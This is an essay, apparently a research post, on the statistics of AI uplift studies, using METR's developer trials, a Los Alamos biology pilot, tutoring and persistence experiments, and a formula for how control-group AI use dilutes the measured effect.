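The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, however, was about 25% faster with AI, and Willison cited this in support of his theory. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. That developer had been slower with AI, and adding their tasks to the group with more than 50 hours moves its estimate from a 25% speed-up to roughly zero. Because one person's correction removes the speed-up,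 the result is not much evidence about experienced users in either direction.

Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, replied to Willison that earlier studies had found speed-ups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools, so a learning curve could not explain why this trial came out differently. That argument is weakened by the fact that several of those studies used small, self-contained tasks. A beginner may find it much easier to get useful code from AI for a new program than for a project with a million lines of code and ten years of unwritten conventions. Rush also conceded that people might pick up some skills only after hundreds of hours, and that the trial could show little about those skills.

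The data are therefore evidence against a learning curve that developers would overcome in a few dozen hours, but they don't rule out a longer one. Willison accepted Rush's warning against explaining the result by a single factor. The factor that stood out most to him was that these developers already knew their projects extremely well. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence for this factor, because AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best.

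### Someone who never had AI, or someone who has just lost it

Rush added in the same reply that if the developers had all had far more practice with AI, they might have become worse at programming without it. The measured speed-up would then have been larger even if they worked no faster with AI than before. "It's just plain hard to figure out what the right baseline should be," he wrote. The paper raises the same possibility but does not test it.

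The right baseline depends on the decision. A company that wants to know how much an AI outage would slow its staff should compare their performance with AI to their performance just after losing it, which is the 12-hour figure in the example above. An economist who wants to know how much AI has added to output should use people who never adopted it as the baseline, which is the 10-hour figure. Both baselines may be wrong for a developer worried about misuse, because an attacker who already relies on AI and cannot get the newest model will probably use an older one.

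A trial can directly measure how much an outage slows a programmer who habitually uses AI by taking it away. It is much harder to measure how fast she would work if she had never adopted AI. Researchers could randomly assign people to adopt AI or abstain for a year and then time both groups, but few people would agree to abstain. They could compare habitual users with people who have never used AI, but that comparison would not be randomised, and the groups will differ in other ways. They could also let control participants work without AI for some weeks before timing them, although how fast old skills return is itself a question about carry-over.

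*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes a cheaper way around the problem. Researchers would estimate how long each task would have taken an unaided person in 2022, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then time only people who use the latest AI. The post estimates a cost of about $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI. Nobody has to work without AI, but the unaided times are estimated rather than measured. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the study would report twice the true speed-up for that task. Forecasts by METR's developers of their own unaided times had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times, and people estimating how long someone else would have taken in a past year may do worse.

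Asking people how much AI helps them does not remove these confounds either. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, those with more AI experience reported larger gains. They may be better at using AI, or they may have become worse at working without it, which would lower the baseline for their comparison. People who find AI useful are also probably more likely to keep using it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but METR warns that participants in its early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

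### The follow-up trial

METR's first trial had sixteen developers using early-2025 models, so it could not show how the effect was changing. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten returning developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider the second trial's results unreliable. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomized each task but paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

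| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero. The larger saving among returning developers is weak evidence that experience helps, because the gap between the two groups is only about one standard error, and gaps of that size often occur by chance.

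The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, because the gap would be a little over two standard errors if the two estimates were independent. The cause of the change is still unclear. The models had improved, the developers had had more time to practise with AI and to lose the habit of working without it, and the later figure does not include six of the original 16 developers. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

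Its main reason is that developers had become unwilling to give up AI. Becker and colleagues noted in the first trial that heavy users might decline to take part, though nobody mentioned this during recruitment, and only one participant said afterwards that having to work without AI would keep them out of a future study. By the second trial, a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

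### How much withheld tasks can distort the result

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% of the time on the other 40. Her average saving is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%.

Now suppose she withholds half of the tasks on which AI saves 60%. She submits 80 tasks, and the average saving on those is

(60 × 10% + 20 × 60%) / 80 = 22.5%.

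If she withheld all 40, it would be 10%. Randomisation cannot correct this, because the coin toss comes after she has chosen what to submit. The trial gives an unbiased estimate for the 80 submitted tasks, and collecting more tasks in the same way would only bring the estimate closer to 22.5%.

The error grows when people decline to take part in the trial. Suppose eight developers would each save 30% across all their work and two heavy users would each save 55%, for an average saving of 35%. If the heavy users decline and the other eight withhold tasks as above, the measured saving will still be 22.5%.

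METR's figure of 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks, so nobody can use it to calculate the bias in the follow-up. A later trial could ask participants to log every task they withhold. If the developer in the example reported withholding 20 of her 100 tasks, and AI saved between 0% and 100% of the time on those, her overall saving would be between 18% and 38%. That range is wide but contains the true figure of 30%, and calculating it requires no guess about why she withheld the tasks.

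METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. That follows only if people withhold the tasks on which AI actually saves more time. If the developer in the example had picked her 20 tasks at random, the average saving would have stayed at 30%. People choose tasks by how much time they expect to save, and those expectations can be wrong. Participants in the first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. People may also prefer AI because the work feels easier, and 69% of developers in that trial kept using Cursor after it ended. Still, a developer who expects to save 18 hours out of 20 is unlikely to be wrong about the direction of the effect, so METR's conclusion is plausible, though its data cannot confirm it.

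Some developers also submitted tasks and then failed to finish the ones they had to do without AI. One completed none of them. This causes a different problem, because the tasks completed in the two conditions are no longer comparable, even though they were assigned at random. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and the other half take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If developers finish everything, the average is 11 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, a saving of 83%. If they abandon every 20-hour task they have to do by hand, the average without AI falls to 2 hours and the saving to 5%. Adjusting for forecast length would raise the saving only to 10%, the figure for short tasks, because there would be no long tasks done by hand to compare with those done with AI.

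### Training people and testing their AI skill

One way to deal with uneven AI skill is to train everyone before randomising access to the model. The difference between the groups then no longer includes the benefit of the training, as it did in Hong and colleagues' biology trial. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, a guide for software companies, Shore (2026) recommends that people practise working both with and without AI before the comparison starts. For habitual users, the practice without AI may be more useful, since it gives them time to get used to working alone again.

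Training participants changes the estimand to the effect of AI on trained people, which is a drawback if most real users will have no training. Training may also achieve little. The developers in METR's study had training, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. If mastery takes hundreds of hours, researchers will have to recruit people who already have it, who are also the most likely to refuse to work without AI.

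Researchers can also measure AI skill. Self-reported hours of use are a poor guide, as the late correction about Cursor experience showed. A better measure is a pre-test with two short tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without. Someone who does well only on the task with AI may be skilled at using the model, dependent on it, or both, and a single test score would hide the difference between the two results. Researchers can then block on the two scores or adjust for them, though in a very small trial, adjusting for the second score may lose more precision than it gains.

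None of this brings back people who refuse to take part. To include them, METR considered changing the tasks, the pay and the unit of randomisation.

### Fixed tasks

If researchers set the tasks, participants cannot withhold any. METR lists this among its options and describes it as a return to a simpler design. Becker and colleagues avoided it in the first trial because set tasks tend to be self-contained and need little background knowledge. They cite an earlier study in which developers wrote a very basic web server, a job that probably resembles much of the text that models learn from. Set tasks also remove developers' familiarity with their own projects, which seems to have been one of the main reasons AI failed to help them.

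Researchers also have to decide which tasks to hold fixed. In a note on task choice, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and she writes eight a day instead of four, along with the same four documents.

Her old workload took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, a speed-up of 1.33. Her new workload takes 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it, a speed-up of 1.5. METR shows that if she divides her time sensibly and knows how much AI helps with each task, the value of her work rises by a factor between these two. The gap between the two speed-ups grows as AI improves. In a second example, where AI makes code changes five times faster, the speed-up is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, and value rises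 by a factor of 2.24.

A researcher who copies tasks from the current work of habitual AI users will therefore tend to overstate how much AI has increased the value of those users' work, because many of the tasks are worth doing only now that AI has made them easier. Using tasks from before people had AI will tend to understate the increase.

### Higher pay and shorter trials

METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people comply. It thinks the cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to the refusals, though less than developers' rising expectations of AI did. A developer who values her time at $150 an hour loses $100 for every hour she works at $50. If a task takes her 2 hours with AI and 20 without, doing it by hand costs her an extra $1,800. Paying her $150 an hour would remove that loss, but the work would still be tedious.

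METR expects randomised trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because participants must still be paid to do some tasks without it. At $150 an hour, one task of this kind costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without it, so nearly all the money goes to the control condition.

The median respondent to METR's survey would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which gives a rough idea of what people might demand to work without it. METR calls this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied enormously and partly because it had to estimate salaries with an AI model. It suggests that a future survey should actually take away some respondents' access for a month. People would then have a reason to answer carefully, and researchers would learn how much a trial must pay to keep its heaviest AI users.

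A short, well-paid trial can show how people cope with a few days without AI, but not how they would work if they had months to adapt.

### Randomising people instead of tasks

In another of METR's options, each developer is randomly assigned to use AI for all tasks or for none. This reduces selection bias in which tasks developers submit, because AI use is no longer randomized separately for each task. But METR expects it to worsen selection bias in which developers join, since anyone who does might have to give up AI completely, and to make effects harder to detect.

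How much precision it loses depends on how far developers differ from one another. With m tasks per developer, let ρ be the share of the variation in completion times that comes from stable differences between developers. If AI has the same effect on everyone, randomising people instead of tasks multiplies the variance of the estimate by

(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ).

The follow-up had about 14 tasks per developer. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 4.5 times what it would be if researchers randomised each task, so 800 tasks provide as much information as about 180 individually randomised ones. If ρ is 0.02, the variance rises by less than a third. The lower figure may be closer to METR's case, because Becker and colleagues found that differences between developers explained very little after accounting for the forecasts. Differences in how much AI helps each person would increase the variance further,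 but refusals may well be the more serious problem with this design.

If people must agree to either condition before they learn which one they are in, refusals make the sample less representative but leave the two groups comparable. But if heavy AI users quit after learning they are in the control group, only that group loses them, and the groups are no longer comparable.

### Comparing two levels of AI

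Few people will object to a trial in which everyone has some AI. Shore expects many companies to compare a lot of expensive AI with a little cheap AI, rather than with none. METR has since piloted a version of this, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). All participants had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a script for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

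Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, and nobody could hold back a task. Loss of unaided skill matters much less when both groups have a capable model, although people may still be more practised with one model than with the other. But METR's design has no comparison with unaided work, so the 1.8 is the gain from replacing one model with another on a single programming task. Researchers could multiply a series of such ratios to track progress from model to model if the task and the kind of participant stayed the same. They would still need at least one trial in which some people did the task without AI to convert that series into uplift over unaided work.

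## Repeated attempts

Two trials of the same model, on the same task and with equally skilled people, can produce very different estimates of uplift if one allows a single try and the other allows ten. A trial's attempt rule sets how many tries participants get, what help they receive between tries, and which try the researchers score. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of the first try, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay comparable, because the people who try again are usually those who have failed.

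### How extra tries change the uplift

Someone who succeeds with probability p on each try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success within k tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Take a model that raises the chance of success on any single try from 20% to 60%.

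| Tries allowed | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 40 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 84% | 48 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 67% | 99% | 32 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 89% | over 99.9% | 11 | 1.1 |

The difference grows at first because the second try adds 24 points to the AI group (60% of the 40% who failed) and only 16 to the control group (20% of the 80% who failed). From the third try on, the control group gains more because far more of its members have yet to succeed. The ratio between the groups' success rates shrinks with every try. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio, so by their definition the same model gives an uplift of 3 when people get one try and 1.1 when they get ten.

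Odds ratios instead rise with more tries. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The AI group's odds are 6 times the control group's after one try, 9 times after two and more than 1,000 times after ten. Readers need to know which measure each study uses before comparing results. The headline figure of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues is an odds ratio, and the underlying accuracies are about 5% and 17%.

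On very hard tasks, extra tries barely change the ratio between success rates with and without AI. If the chance of success per try is 1% without AI and 2% with it, ten tries raise these to 9.6% and 18.3%. The ratio falls only from 2 to 1.9, while the difference grows from 1 percentage point to almost 9. Extra tries can therefore make uplift easier to detect on tasks that hardly anyone completes, and hide it on tasks that most people eventually complete.

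The right number of tries to allow depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who can afford only one batch of materials, or who will be caught after one failure, has one try, while someone with a spare computer and a free month may have hundreds.

### When tries are not independent

The formula assumes that everyone in a group has the same chance of success, but real people differ. A control group's 20% could come from a quarter of people who succeed 80% of the time and three quarters who never succeed. Ten tries would then take the group to 25%, rather than the 89% the formula gives. If the model raises the share of capable people from one quarter to three quarters, the AI group starts at 60% and ends at 75%. The difference grows from 40 points to 50, and the ratio stays at 3. A trial with a single try would give 20% and 60% whether or not people's chances differ within each group,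 so it cannot show whether ten tries would narrow the gap or widen it.

People also learn from failure. A control participant who has ruined one sample knows which step to watch next time. If control participants' success rate rises from 20% on the first try to 50% on the second, while AI users' rate stays at 60%, then 60% of the control group and 84% of the AI group will have succeeded after two tries. That gap of 24 points is half what it would be if the tries were independent.

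Comparing success rates on the second try alone can mislead about whether the model still helps people who have had some practice, because only people who failed try again, and the model affects who fails. For example, a study might have 200 people in each group, half of them skilled and half unskilled, and a model that doubles everyone's chance of success on every try.

| | Without AI | With AI |
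|---|---|---|
| Skilled person's chance per try | 50% | 100% |
| Unskilled person's chance per try | 10% | 20% |
| Successes on the first try | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Who tries again | 50 skilled, 90 unskilled | 80 unskilled |
| Successes on the second try | 34 of 140 (24%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Successes within two tries | 94 of 200 (47%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

On the second try, the model appears to do slight harm, although it doubles everyone's chances. With its help, all the skilled people in the AI group succeeded on the first try, so only unskilled people try again. More participants would not remove this bias. Comparing total successes within two tries is fair, because the totals count all 200 people in each group.

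### The Los Alamos pilot

The rates of 20% and 60% match the first-try results of a real trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. They attempted a routine three-day exercise in which bacteria make a harmless protein. Five, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Each day's work depended on the day before, and anyone who failed could try a second time. At the end, the researchers tested the samples for the protein.

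| Result | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT | Two-sided exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first try | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Completed within two tries | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Confirmed product within two tries | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. Four of the ten people completed the task on the first try, and there are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten. In 110 of them, the split between the groups is at least as uneven as 3 to 1, so the p-value is 110/210, or 0.52. The other two results each have an odd number of successes, split as evenly as possible between the groups, so their p-values are 1.

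Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot was too small for a significance test, and they argue that such studies should describe how people use AI instead of testing whether it helps. That is a reasonable use of ten people, though it does not produce an estimate of uplift. They observed, for example, that an earlier multimodal version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

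Counting success within two attempts instead of on the first halves the apparent effect, from 40 percentage points to 20. It also means a follow-up study would need more people. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a trial needs about 20 people per group if the true rates are 20% and 60%, but about 80 per group if they are 60% and 80%.

Two of the four control participants who tried again completed the task, as did one of the two ChatGPT users who tried again. If attempts were independent, a second attempt would raise the control group's expected success rate from 20% to 36%, or 1.8 people out of five, but three succeeded. With a true success rate of 20%, two or more of four people would succeed about 18% of the time, so luck is a plausible explanation, as are practice, expert help and some uneven restarts.

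The paper is inconsistent about how many people in the control group succeeded on their second try. The text describes one, but its total of three out of five requires two, because only one person had succeeded at first. The participant table lists two, participants 1 and 5. With only one second-try success, the result within two tries would have been 2 of 5 in the control group against 4 of 5 in the other group, and the gap would have stayed at 40 points.

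Participants also restarted from different points. According to the description of the design, people who failed could attempt the whole three-day process again. But in the table, participants 1 and 2, both in the control group, resumed at day two, while the other four who retried, including both ChatGPT users, started again from day one. Resuming at day two saves a day and removes one chance to fail. The advantage was probably small, since people passed day one in 13 of 14 attempts and nearly all the failures came on day two. In a group of five, though, participant 1's success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points.

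Expert help is a larger problem. When participants said they were stuck, a specialist offered help, such as with writing another prompt, without explicitly leading them to the next step. When someone could not continue, a specialist gave brief guidance on how to approach the second try. Four control participants and two ChatGPT users went on to a second try, so more of this guidance may have gone to the control group. The control participants' second tries show what people can do with the internet and an expert. Help during the first try could have affected even the comparison of one success with three. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the control group's completion rate as the rate for unaided novices, because they chose to help people who were stuck.

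The last row of the table depends on what the researchers had decided to count as success. Participants 5 and 9, one in each group, completed every day's work, but the final test found none of the protein.

### AI can change the number of tries

A model can also change how many attempts people can make in the time they have. Suppose that in an eight-hour session, each attempt takes two hours without AI and succeeds 20% of the time. Four attempts give a 59% chance of success. If checking the model's long answers stretches each attempt to four hours but raises its success rate to 30%, people have time for only two attempts, and their chance of finishing that day falls to 51%. If the model instead halved the time per attempt without changing the success rate, eight attempts would give an 83% chance.

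*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a school experiment. The researchers randomised more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee, aged roughly 11 to 14, to practise maths on a computer platform with or without an AI tutor. After a wrong answer, pupils without the tutor saw a worked solution, while the tutor led its pupils through the problem step by step without giving them the answer. The researchers also randomised whether pupils could move on when they liked or had to answer three questions in a row correctly first.

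In the first exercise, pupils working under the three-in-a-row rule completed about 9.8 questions without AI and 6.9 with it. The following figures, calculated from the published estimates, show how this difference affects the accuracy comparison.

| Question | Reached it, without / with AI | First answer right, all pupils, without / with AI | First answer right, pupils who reached it, without / with AI |
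|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% / 98% | 34% / 43% | 35% / 44% |
| Third | 92% / 88% | 39% / 45% | 42% / 51% |
| Fifth | 68% / 58% | 29% / 30% | 43% / 51% |

Almost everyone reached the first question, so the 9-point gain there comes from a fair comparison of randomised groups. Among pupils who reached the fifth question, those with the AI tutor did 8 points better, but the share of all pupils who answered it correctly was practically the same in both groups. Neither figure isolates the tutor's effect on a fifth question, because some pupils ran out of time before reaching it and others had already answered three in a row and moved on. Oreopoulos and colleagues warn that the treatment itself affects whether pupils reach later questions.

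After a mistake, the tutor raised the chance of getting the next question right from 32% to 40%. Pupils who recovered needed fewer further tries with AI (2.2, compared with 3.2 without it) but more time (8.2 minutes, compared with 5.3). These figures describe only pupils who made mistakes, and the AI affected which pupils made them. By the end of the first exercise, about 57% of AI pupils and 58% of the others had answered three questions in a row correctly. A researcher would therefore report a clear benefit when scoring the first question but none when scoring success within the lesson.

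The three-in-a-row rule had a much larger effect than the tutor. Without AI, it raised the share of pupils who answered three questions in a row correctly from 30% to 58%, but it had no detectable effect on a test a week later. Some of that increase could have come from extra tries alone. A pupil with a constant 40% chance of answering each question correctly has a 6% chance of getting the first three right, and a 31% chance of getting three in a row somewhere in the first ten. When a trial lets people continue until they meet a target, many can succeed without becoming much more skilled.

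### What happens after the AI is taken away

People who give up also make fewer attempts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants solved problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the rest worked alone. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone was given the same three problems to work on without help. Participants could skip a problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

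| Experiment | Solved unaided, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2, fractions | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3, reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

The first experiment probably overstates the effect because of a selection problem like the one in second tries. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. Weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the extreme case where none of the excluded people would have solved any of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

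The researchers saw this problem and replaced the filter in the second experiment with a short test that everyone took before any AI was available. Exclusion rates were then nearly equal, at 12% and 13%, and the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6. The 6-point gap is more trustworthy. The reading experiment also used a question from before the AI phase as its filter, and its gap was 13 points.

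The remaining loss may have several causes, including that people who had the AI practised less on their own and that some may have been annoyed to lose it halfway through. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst afterwards, solving 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one. Nobody knows how long the loss lasts, because people did the final problems immediately after losing the AI.

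Other tools may have the opposite effect. In the Tennessee experiment, pupils under the three-in-a-row rule were given a question from the first exercise a week later, without AI. Those who had used the tutor scored 40%, against 37% for the others (p = 0.065). Oreopoulos and colleagues contrast their tutor, which withholds answers, with unrestricted GPT-4, which supplies them. In an earlier trial in high-school maths, pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 did better in practice and worse in the exam. Whether a tool withholds or supplies answers can therefore affect how well people later work unaided.

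### When one person works with and without AI

These after-effects matter for any study that compares people with themselves. In a crossover design, each participant does one task with AI and another without it, and a randomly chosen half use AI first. This cancels out stable differences in skill, but carry-over from the first task can distort the second score.

Let P be the number of points that people gain on a second task simply from having warmed up on a first. Let C₁ be the further change in someone's unaided score because she worked with AI beforehand, and C₀ the further change in her AI-assisted score because she worked without it beforehand. For people who start with AI, the score with AI minus the score without it is

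uplift − P − C₁,

and for people who start without AI it is

uplift + P + C₀.

The average of the two is

uplift + (C₀ − C₁)/2.

The practice effect P cancels because the crossover balances the order of the conditions. If everyone worked without AI first, all of P would count as uplift. Carry-over cancels only if it is the same in both directions. If using AI lowers people's scores on their next unaided task by 6 points, as in the second fractions experiment, C₁ is −6, and the crossover overstates uplift by 3 points when C₀ is zero. If AI users instead learn something they can reuse, C₁ is positive and the crossover understates uplift.

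A design with many short tasks can be more exposed to carry-over. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ten people alternated between the two conditions for two months, in an order the researchers fixed rather than randomized. Strict alternation spreads gradual improvement almost evenly over both conditions, but every unaided task after the first comes straight after one with AI. If carry-over lasts for one task, the error is therefore all of C₀ − C₁ rather than half.

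The carry-over that Liu and colleagues found is too small to explain Zhang and colleagues' results. On one set of virology questions, Zhang and colleagues' participants scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Carry-over would explain the whole gap only if using AI on one task lowered people's scores on the next by 23 points. An effect of the size Liu and colleagues found could matter a great deal in a study with a gap of 5 points.

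Carry-over is hard to detect in a small trial. A researcher can add each person's two scores and check whether the average total differs by order, since without carry-over the averages should be equal. But this check compares different people, so it lacks the precision of the crossover's within-person comparison, and with five people in each order it will miss all but very large effects. A safer check is to report the first task separately, which gives an ordinary randomised comparison because nobody has yet worked under the other condition.

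Whether to accept some carry-over depends on the size of the trial. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5. With ten people, chance error has a standard deviation of about 6 points in a crossover and 13 in a comparison of two separate groups of five, so the crossover is more accurate even with a carry-over bias of 3 points. With 200 people, the figures fall to 1.4 and 2.8, and the same bias makes the crossover less accurate. The margin of error does not include this bias, so a large crossover can have a narrow margin of error around a wrong estimate.

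A crossover is defensible when the tasks are equally hard, solving one reveals nothing about the next, and the after-effects of using AI are brief or small compared with the uplift. Separate short questions or programming tasks can meet these requirements. A rest between conditions may relieve tiredness or annoyance, but people will not forget a method they have learned. A crossover therefore makes little sense for a task like the one at Los Alamos, because someone who has grown the bacteria with ChatGPT is no longer a novice when they repeat the task without it.

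### Choosing and reporting an attempt rule

Before anyone starts, researchers should write down the maximum number of tries, the time limit, what ends a try, and whether participants start again from the beginning or resume where they failed. They should also specify which try counts and how to score someone who declines another one. Otherwise, they can choose these rules after seeing the results.

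A report should give both first-try and cumulative success rates, with everyone assigned to each group in the denominator. Together, they show how far the control group catches up over repeated attempts. Second-try success rates among people who failed the first time describe what happened, but they don't measure uplift. To measure how much AI helps on a second try, a researcher can ask everyone to attempt a similar task, including those who succeeded the first time. This takes more resources, and it measures the combined effect of having AI on the second try and having had it on the first.

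When people can try repeatedly over days or weeks, a time-to-success curve shows more than any single cut-off. It plots the share of each group that has succeeded by each point in time, so a reader can see whether AI users finish sooner, finish more often, or both. A convenient summary is the restricted mean time to success. The researcher fixes an end date, gives anyone who has not succeeded by then the full length of the period, and averages. Counting each daily entry in the Los Alamos table as one day, with a limit of six days, gives

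control group: (3 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 6)/5 = 4.6 days

ChatGPT group: (3 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 6)/5 = 4.0 days.

The difference is 0.6 days, and an exact test that reshuffles the ten people between the groups gives a p-value of 0.62. Unlike the count of successes within two tries, this measure reflects that three ChatGPT users succeeded on their first try, but it is still limited by the sample of ten people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week trial with time-to-success estimands specified in advance, in which participants could try each task as often as they liked. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group succeeded, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). The AI group's restricted mean time to success was about six days shorter (p = 0.02), and it needed fewer attempts. The time result deserves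 some caution because it is the only significant one of five such comparisons. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so the timing partly reflects which task they chose to do first.

Both groups should have the same amount of time, but they won't get the same number of tries if AI changes how fast people work. Researchers cannot then hold both constant, so they have to decide which one limits people in the situation they care about. Expensive materials limit tries, while a deadline limits time. Recording the best answer so far at regular intervals lets readers compare the groups at different time limits. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that on most sets of questions AI users kept improving as they worked, while people without AI hardly improved. A short time limit would have made the uplift in that study look smaller, whereas it makes uplift look larger when the control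 group is catching up.

Researchers can ban help between tries or standardise it. A ban prevents help from affecting the comparison, but people who are stuck then stop early and provide no information about later steps. Standardised help could be one printed page that participants in both groups receive after a failed try. Even identical help may be worth more to people without AI, because the model might already have told the others what is on the page. Any uplift measured this way applies to people who have access to that page.

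Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a third option, dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Someone who fails on day one would receive a correctly prepared sample for day two. Everyone then reaches every stage without an expert's advice, so the comparison at each stage includes all randomised participants. The trial still has to report how many people would have completed the whole task without replacement samples, because they would not receive these outside the study.

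## Control participants who use AI, and AI-group participants who do not

A researcher can randomise who is allowed to use an AI model, but participants still decide whether to use it. Some control participants use AI against the rules, which researchers call contamination, and some AI-group participants never open the model. Both make the groups more alike than the researcher intended, so the measured uplift usually shrinks even if the model helps a great deal.

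### How AI reaches a control group

One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be much more common in uplift studies than in drug trials. A patient in a control group probably can't get an experimental drug, but a control participant with an internet connection can open a chatbot in seconds.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study at Anthropic, tested whether programmers learn less about an unfamiliar code library when AI helps them use it. In the first pilot, with 39 participants, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway, copying the instructions out and pasting the results back in. In the second pilot, with 107 participants, the researchers gave explicit warnings, but about 25% still used AI.

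Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform, which allowed screen recording, and saw no forbidden AI use in two further pilots of 20 people each. If half of those 40 people were controls and a quarter of controls were still cheating, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 0.3%, so luck probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the platform and the recording changed together, so we can't tell from the pilots which of them reduced the cheating.

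Control participants can also use AI without meaning to. Many search engines put an AI-written summary above their results, so a participant who reads one gets help from a language model even if they obey an instruction not to use chatbots. Ordinary work software also has AI built in. In the company trial described in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), every developer already had access to the AI features, so the setup instructions told the control group to switch them off. Anyone who skipped that step would have seen AI suggestions as they typed.

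Long trials also leave participants unsupervised between sessions. For example, a control participant in Hong and colleagues' biology trial could have asked a chatbot at home about the next day's work.

### The dilution formula

Suppose AI adds 30 points to the score of anyone who uses it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares participants by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used AI. The difference it finds may be less than 30 points, depending on whether each participant would use AI if assigned to the AI group and whether they would use it if assigned to the control group.

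| Kind of participant | Uses AI if in the AI group | Uses AI if in the control group | Share of participants | Points gained from being in the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | No | 49% | 30 |
| Always-user | Yes | Yes | 20% | 0 |
| Never-user | No | No | 31% | 0 |

The researcher cannot tell which kind a particular person is, since an AI user in the AI group may be a complier or an always-user. But random assignment gives both groups the same mix on average. Let p₁ be the share of the AI group that uses AI and p₀ the share of the control group that does. Compliers and always-users together make up p₁, and always-users alone make up p₀, so the share of compliers is p₁ − p₀. Only compliers' results depend on their assignment. The average difference between the groups is therefore

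intention-to-treat difference = (p₁ − p₀) × effect on compliers.

If 69% of the AI group uses AI and nobody in the control group does, the observed difference is 0.69 × 30, or about 21 points. If 20% of the control group also uses it, the difference falls to 0.49 × 30, or about 15 points.

The same dilution makes a real effect harder to detect. If the spread of scores stays the same, the number of participants a trial needs grows with the square of the factor by which the effect shrinks. A trial that would need 20 people per group if everyone followed their assignment needs about 42 per group when the gap in AI use between the groups is 69 percentage points, and about 83 when it is 49.

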